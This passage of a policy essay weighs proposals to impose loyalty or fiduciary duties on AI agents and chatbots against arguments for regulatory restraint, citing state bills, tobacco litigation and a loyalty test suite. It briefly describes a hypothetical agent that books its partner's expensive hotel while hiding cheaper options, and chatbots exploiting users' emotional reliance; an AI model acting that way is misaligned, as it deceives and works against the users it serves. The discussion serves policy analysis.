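They argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because a user cannot see the options the agent rejected. If such a travel agent books its partner's expensive hotel, the traveller never sees the cheaper one with better reviews. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks would extend a similar duty to chatbots that win vulnerable users' trust, and bar companies from taking kickbacks or exploiting emotional reliance.

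The FTC's loose unfairness test of the 1970s shows the risk of standards as broad as this. Genasci Smith and colleagues partly avoid the problem by limiting the duty to tasks that a user has delegated, starting with health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. Compliance would still be hard to measure. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, an early attempt to test agents for loyalty, uses 47 scenarios and cautions that its pass rates describe only those scenarios. It would be much easier to show that a company took a commission than that its agent was disloyal.

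### The case for restraint

Ambrose writes that "every wave of new technology triggers a legislative reflex" to protect children. She warns that vague duties to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful conversations about mental health or sexuality, and that a ban on targeted advertising would take free services away from poorer families. She accepts that chatbots need rules on suicidal conversations and on disclosing paid content. By November 2026, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and it is unlikely that all of them are well drafted.

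The subliminal scare supports her warning, although banning a technique that hardly anyone used did almost no harm. A mistaken ban on chatbots for teenagers would affect many people, since roughly half of American teenagers say they have used companion chatbots. KidVid also supports the warning, because the backlash still limits what the FTC can do for children.

Ambrose also rejects the comparison with cigarettes, because smoking harms every smoker whatever the brand, while chatbots differ from one another and research has not shown that they damage health on that scale. She is right about the scale. Sugared cereal is a closer comparison, because its harm also depended on the product and the child. But cigarette regulators did not always need a dangerous product to justify a rule. The reason for banning secret payments to recommend a book would be the concealment, which was also the FCC's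 objection to hidden messages.

Reason argues for waiting because it prefers consumer protection that grows out of court cases, and the first lawsuits over chatbots have barely begun. Those lawsuits may well expose useful documents, but that can take decades. The states settled with the tobacco companies 34 years after the Surgeon General's report, and for most of that time the companies had the files that would have resolved the argument about young smokers. Companies can also settle before a jury hears a case, as Character Technologies and Google did, and a settlement sets no precedent on what a company owes a lonely teenager.
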